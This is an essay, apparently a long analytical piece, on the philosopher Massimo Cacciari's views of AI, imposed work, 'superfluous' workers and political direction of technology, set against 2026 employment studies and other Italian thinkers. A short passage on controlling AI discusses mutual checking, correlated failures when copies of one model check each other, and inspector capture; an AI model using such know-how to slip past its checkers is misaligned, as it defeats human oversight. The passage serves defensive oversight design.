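Cacciari holds that technology always carries an idea of how to live. An intelligence that pursues each task without distraction, and without the complications of a human mind, becomes a model of what work should be. He sees two ways forward and calls the choice between them the crossroads of the epoch.

In the first, AI frees people from imposed work, which he defines broadly as any work that does not express the worker's own singularity and free consciousness. The transcript confusingly uses both "non-necessary" and "necessary" for this work, but he also calls it "imposed" and "servile", which is clearer. Such a liberation is logically possible, and he calls the prospect extraordinary. He therefore finds it ridiculous to demonise technology, which he sees as a formidable instrument the human mind created to spare itself toil.

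On the second path, AI becomes the standard to which human work must conform, and people have to get rid of the "imperfections" that come from being free. Society splits into the "creatives" who develop the systems, together with those who finance and organise their work, and everyone else. The latter either learn to work obediently or become superfluous. Cacciari connects "superfluous" with the Latin *superfluens*, overflowing, and adds bitterly that such people had better flow away, while society assists them "in some way". He thinks the world is on this path, moving at a speed that would have seemed unthinkable a few years earlier, though there is perhaps still time to react.

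Cacciari's distinction between free and imposed work is too sharp. Mari, in *Il lavoro e l'Intelligenza Artificiale generativa*, finds that people in every job strive to some degree for control over their time, more room to decide and original solutions to problems. A nurse follows instructions for most of a shift and still makes dozens of decisions that nobody wrote down. On Cacciari's definition, it is hard to say whether she should want to be free of her job. On Mari's view, she can ask a better question about whether a new system leaves her more or less room to decide. Two hospitals could buy the same software and get opposite results if one used it to take over the paperwork and the other to time her visits to each bed. Both of Cacciari's paths can therefore exist at once, even in the same city.

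The model of obedient work is also older than AI. Seghezzi (2026), in *La domanda sbagliata sull’Ai*, argues that we reduced work to performance because we no longer knew how to define a human being, and that we won't get a definition from technology. The Chicago motto suggests that the habit was well established by 1933. If so, AI is competing for jobs that employers had already reduced to measurable output and could organise differently. This makes the second path look less inevitable than it sounds when Cacciari says that human work "will have to" adapt.

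### Are people becoming superfluous?

Employment studies published in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether AI is making people superfluous. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, reported that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part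 of the drop.

AI may well be making it harder for young people to start out in some occupations. That is a serious problem, but it is far from a society divided between creatives and the superfluous. Cacciari could fairly reply that such a division would begin with the young, because firms find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss staff, and that the models are still improving quickly. His forecast may turn out to be right, but he was wrong to describe it as already happening in plain sight.

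The American and French results also raise a doubt about his claim that workers who conform to the machine's way of working can stay, while the rest become superfluous. Young people seem to be losing ground in the jobs researchers call "exposed", where AI can do many of the tasks. Someone who offers fast, obedient work on fixed tasks is competing with AI where it is strongest. Conforming could then be the quickest way to become superfluous, and workers would do better to cultivate the judgement and willingness to object that Cacciari wants to protect.

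Employment figures can't show whether the remaining jobs are becoming more servile. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much say people have over their tasks, methods and pace before and after their employer adopts AI. This would test the lecture more fairly, since Cacciari is at least as worried about how people will work as about how many will have a job.

The word "superfluous" also makes people sound more passive than they are in his own journalism. *Dalla precarietà dei giovani alla guerra* (Cacciari, 2026), his *La Stampa* column of 30 March, discusses a referendum that the Italian right had just lost. According to its subheading, young people stopped abstaining in order to tell the government that the situation had become intolerable. People whom employers don't need can still vote, and governments have to take them into account.

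Whether AI frees anyone from imposed work depends heavily on who receives the money it generates, an economic question Cacciari leaves to others. An article in Lavoro Diritti Europa, an Italian labour law journal, points out that real wages are growing more slowly than productivity and that labour's share of national income keeps falling. After the Second World War, workers received a significant part of each gain in productivity, and the article raises the question of where and why that mechanism broke. Without something to replace that mechanism, a person who loses a dull job to a machine has free time but no income to live on.

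According to the same article, OpenAI published its own proposals on 6 April 2026, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests a tax on robots and a public fund. This is uncomfortably close to Cacciari's second path, because one of the leading "creatives" is working out how to assist everyone else. But Altman cannot levy a tax himself, so a parliament would have to pass it, set the rate and decide who gets the money.

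## What Cacciari asks politics to do

Cacciari also wants politicians, rather than executives, to decide what AI is for. At the end of the Turin dialogue in March 2025, he said that politics "must govern and direct" technology, which offers great possibilities of liberation but can also lead to dystopia. He added that we have reached the bottom of the well and can only climb. Martinetti thought these closing words sounded dutiful, because the rest of the evening had been mostly pessimistic.

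Cacciari did not tell the audience which law, institution or budget would provide this direction. His proposals become more concrete the further they move from technology, in the sense that a member of parliament who agreed with him would have a clearer idea of what to vote for.

### From great politics to half a page

Cacciari's most general proposals concern what politicians should be like. In l'Unità's *La Politica necessaria* (2013), an interview from a politics festival in Mestre, he called for "great politics and great leaders" instead of improvisation. In Bergamo in 2026, he said that politicians pursue what does not yet exist. Both remarks fit his complaint that governments have stopped setting ends, but neither is a specific measure that could be put to a vote.

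Cacciari was more definite about Europe. In Turin he said that all true supporters of European integration had wanted a political union with a common defence at its centre. He called this Europe's only possible destiny, because a continent in a frightening demographic crisis can no longer dream of economic or scientific primacy. A member of parliament could vote for a common defence budget, but Cacciari offered no treaty change, timetable or list of willing countries. Union would also require the agreement of the nationalist governments he sees as an obstacle to it.

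Political union would only partly help Europe deal with AI. A government that bargains for the whole European market has more influence over an American company than Italy has alone, which would address the worry Cacciari raised in Bergamo about single national governments. But *Kaos* treats the United States and China as dependent on technology too, and they already have the central government and army that Europe lacks. If having these doesn't free them from that dependence, Cacciari needs to explain what a united Europe would do differently.

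In Italy, Cacciari has spent much of 2026 telling the centre-left to talk about something other than itself. The Democratic Party, led by Elly Schlein, and the Five Star Movement, led by Giuseppe Conte, are trying to form an alliance known as the *campo largo* ("broad field"). In July, Varani (2026) paraphrased him in *Massimo Cacciari rifà Nanni Moretti* as comparing their debates over primaries and alliances to moving the furniture in a house with creaking foundations.

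In August he told Luca De Carolis of *Il Fatto Quotidiano* that the centre-left had no programmes. In extracts printed by Blitz quotidiano, he said it should move from a purely ideological discourse about rights to urgent problems such as wages, working conditions and health care. Secolo d'Italia's *Cacciari boccia Schlein e Conte* (2026) also quotes his advice that the alliance go back over the fundamentals, "for example the analyses of a certain Karl Marx".

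These are topics rather than policy proposals. He called tax policy central, but asked what the parties thought about it instead of proposing a policy himself. He was more specific elsewhere in 2026, when he suggested a wealth tax.

The advice to reread Marx could lead to a proposal about AI. Companies train language models on the writing of millions of people, most of whom receive nothing for it. Cacciari argues that capitalism appropriates what a whole society knows, and a party that agreed might demand a public share of the companies' profits or ownership. Cacciari doesn't make this proposal in the August extracts.

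He came closest to a programme in an interview on 7 December 2026. Rossitto (2026), in *Il campo largo perderà perché il progetto chiamato Pd è finito*, quotes him as saying that there are no more than three serious things to do, which would fit on a page or even half a page. He would drastically cut spending on ministries and administration, fight tax evasion rigorously, and have Europe take its own initiative for peace in Ukraine. For Ukraine, he suggested that Europeans might send a force to stand between the two armies and see whether they shoot at it too. The idea is risky, but a parliament could vote on it.

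AI is not among the three, which is understandable in advice for an Italian election. But the cuts in the first could make his Turin demand harder to meet. A state that directs technology needs officials who can read a data-centre contract or test a model before a hospital buys it. Cacciari asked for such technical support in 2019. He may want to close useless offices and use the savings to hire engineers, but he mentioned only the cuts.

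None of these proposals involves breaking up AI companies, licensing them or taking them into public ownership. A search also found no proposal by Cacciari to tax the big technology companies, but it did not cover his columns in *L'Espresso* and *La Stampa*, where he may have made one.

### Why not a world state?

Cacciari rejects world government as the answer to the weakness of single states and the danger of a contest between great spaces. He does so in a long note in *Kaos*, which Paolo Perulli summarises in his review of the book. The note discusses an idea of Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on Hegel in the 1930s. Kojève imagined that history would end in a universal state without conflict or politics, where human beings would return to nature like animals.

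Cacciari grants that only a world state could bring justice to everyone. But such a state would need so many resources that only intelligent machines could spare people the toil of producing them. Those machines would need a controller. If the world state has left politics behind, the controller can only be another machine, which needs its own controller, and so on without end.

He is wrong to make abundance a condition of justice. David Hume argued almost the reverse in the eighteenth century, that people need rules of justice because goods are scarce, and that with unlimited plenty nobody would bother to say what belongs to whom. Cacciari himself suggests a wealth tax, which presupposes that a government can make a country fairer by redistributing what it already has. A world state could redistribute some wealth too.

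The regress also depends on control running only from higher controllers to lower ones. Constitutions avoid an endless chain by arranging institutions in a circle, so that each answers to another and none is at the top. A court can strike down a minister's order, parliament can change the law that the court applies, and voters can replace the parliament. Control of AI could work similarly, with company engineers, public inspectors, courts and rival AI systems checking one another's work.

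Such a circle works only if its members are independent. If each checker misses one fault in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, three checkers will all miss the same fault about once in a thousand times. Three copies of one model will tend to miss the same faults, so the rate stays close to one in ten. Inspectors may also rely on money or access from the company they inspect. And people have to understand roughly what the machines are doing, or their part in the checking becomes a formality. Engineers and legislators can reduce these problems bit by bit, whereas they could make no progress against a true infinite regress.

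Mutual control can work between states too. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, even though no government stood above them. Software is much easier to hide than a missile, but the data centres that run the largest models are not. A similar arrangement for AI would suit Cacciari, who wants the great spaces to keep negotiating.

His note is more convincing as an argument against a world state *without politics*. In Perulli's paraphrase, the second machine is meant to avoid "the irrational presence of the Political". Once citizens and their representatives share the control, the Political is present and the regress can stop. But the question of who controls the machines would arise just as much in Italy or a united Europe if either relied on them for its wealth, so the regress gives no special reason to prefer a European state to a world state.

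Perulli also cites a simpler objection from the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr. He wrote in 1944 that building a world community was an ultimate necessity and possibility, but also an ultimate impossibility, because human beings are finite creatures tied to a time and a place. This objection doesn't depend on machines, so sharing control of them wouldn't answer it.

### Directing powers that accept no law above them

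Cacciari's demand in Turin is hard to reconcile with his diagnosis. According to Perulli, he argues in *Il potere che frena* that technical powers tolerate no nomos above them. Taken literally, this means politicians cannot do what he asks. If they can direct technology, then he exaggerated, and states have more power than he usually allows.

He could reply that "tolerate" describes what the owners of technology want, and that they could still lose a fight. Many nineteenth-century factory owners opposed legal limits on the working day, and parliaments imposed them anyway. Some American states have imposed disclosure rules on AI developers, which is a small example of the same thing. On this reading the demand makes sense, because people say that politics *must* do something when it isn't doing it.

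Politicians would still need the strength to win. If Cacciari's book on Weber is right that capitalism cannot do without political authority, they have some, because governments can attach conditions to what they provide. But this is a better reason to think governments can bargain with companies than to think they can direct them, since a government that bargains gets only part of what it wants.

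Esposito gives a different reply in his part of *Kaos*, in a sentence that Perulli quotes. He says that moral strength in politics comes from knowing that the limit between the possible and the impossible cannot be broken, while refusing to stop beating against it. Weber ended his 1919 lecture on politics with the similar thought that people would not have achieved what was possible if they had not repeatedly reached for the impossible.

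Weber thought the effort produced results, though often not the ones people had aimed at. Esposito calls the attempt to cross the limit "vain", which leaves it with only a moral value. Weber's view is more useful to a legislator. A parliament that demands full control over how companies develop AI might fail to get it but still win the right to inspect their models, even though nobody could be sure beforehand that this was possible.

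Weber also insisted that politicians answer for the foreseeable consequences of what they do, and a failed attempt can do harm. If a small country bans a system that its neighbours use, some of its firms may leave, and the next government may treat the failure as proof that nothing can be done. Politicians therefore have to choose which impossible things to reach for, and Cacciari has given them little help with that choice on AI. Perulli takes from *Kaos* the maxim that one should think tragically to avoid tragedy. This is good advice for diplomats, who may prevent a war by imagining it clearly, but someone drafting an AI law also has to decide what the law should require.

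### What other Italian philosophers propose

Maurizio Ferraris told the Turin audience to stop seeing AI as an external threat. He called it an extremely powerful product of humanity, which people should recognise as their own and use for their own ends. Cacciari, who finds it ridiculous to demonise technology, could accept most of this. But Ferraris thinks politics lacks hope more than power. In the 1930s, he said, people had communism, the New Deal or even, for Germans, Nazism to hope for, while the governments of Russia, the United States and Italy now promise only a return to the past.

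Cacciari's remedy is for politics to offer an account of the future, which a party can do before it holds office. It could promise, for example, that AI will bring workers shorter hours rather than dismissals. But describing AI as the product of "humanity" obscures the fact that a few companies own the models, even though millions of people wrote the texts used to train them. An office worker who recognises AI as a human product still has no say over how her employer uses it.

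In *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale*, Daniela Tafani (2025), a philosopher at the University of Pisa, takes up an argument that the American lawyer Louis Brandeis made in 1913. He held that the choice between protecting competition and merely regulating monopolies is a choice between forms of government, because even a benevolent monopoly is a form of absolutism. Tafani uses the term "private government" for the way firms rule their workers without giving them any part in decisions. Producers extend a similar power over their customers. A farmer may be unable to repair a tractor he has bought, for example, because the manufacturer only licenses the software that runs it. Tafani argues that the dominant AI companies decide how the technology develops because they hold both the data and the computing power.

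Tafani therefore has a better answer than Cacciari to the problem of nomos. Corporations exist because the law creates them, and legislators wrote the property rules that make software and data so valuable. So the companies are already under the law, but the law favours them. From the 1970s to the mid-2010s, for instance, American courts worried less about monopoly power itself than about particular uses of it, such as raising prices, and they let many mergers through. Other judges and legislators can decide differently. Tafani concludes that the only democratic approach to AI is an anti-monopoly one. A member of parliament who agreed with her could vote for stricter merger control or a right to repair.

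Her picture of AI is out of date. In May 2025 she described language models as inherently unreliable text generators, useful only where a text just has to look right, and she treated talk of superintelligence as a diversion that suits large companies. Models now do a lot of demanding work. This strengthens her case against monopoly, since control over AI matters more when it is useful, but it also makes breaking up monopolies less likely to be enough. An AI agent can misbehave whoever owns it, and inspectors might find ten small developers in a race harder to supervise than three large ones.

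Cacciari's account of the great spaces suggests another obstacle. Monopoly is a political question, as Tafani says, but governments decide it partly with other governments in mind. Most of the largest AI companies are American, so Italy cannot break them up, and Washington has a reason to keep them large for as long as it sees China as a rival. Tafani also mentions their crucial role in America's "military-digital complex".

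Carlo Galli, who taught the history of political thought at Bologna, is the closest of the three to Cacciari. In his book *Tecnica*, which Demichelis reviewed in November 2025, he argues that there is no cure for technology because it is not a disease. He says people can only understand and manage it, and politics has to free itself from technology and think about ends again. Galli adds that predictive AI tends to copy the present into the future. Tafani makes a similar point about systems that label individual pupils as likely to leave school, since teachers and officials may then treat those pupils in ways that help the prediction come true.

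This gives some practical meaning to Cacciari's remark that the politician pursues what does not yet exist. A ministry can use AI to estimate how many pupils will leave school early, and even to find new ways to keep them there. But it shouldn't let the estimate determine how many early leavers the country is willing to accept, or how much it will spend on them.

Galli also warns that technology is hard to isolate and that people too easily treat it as a being in its own right. Cacciari should heed this warning, because *Kaos* attributes an interest of its own to the worldwide technical and economic system. Galli calls digitalisation a revolution from above, carried out by economic powers, political powers or both. If he is right, politicians cannot simply step back from technology to think about ends, because some of them are helping to drive it.

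Galli does not say who should do the managing. Demichelis complains that citizens of democracies can decide almost everything except science, technology and industry. One remedy would be to give them votes they now lack. Employees could vote on the systems their employer wants to use to measure their work, and a town could vote on a data centre. But if the town rejected the data centre, the company might build it nearby instead, so even this modest form of direction would need several governments to keep to the same rule.
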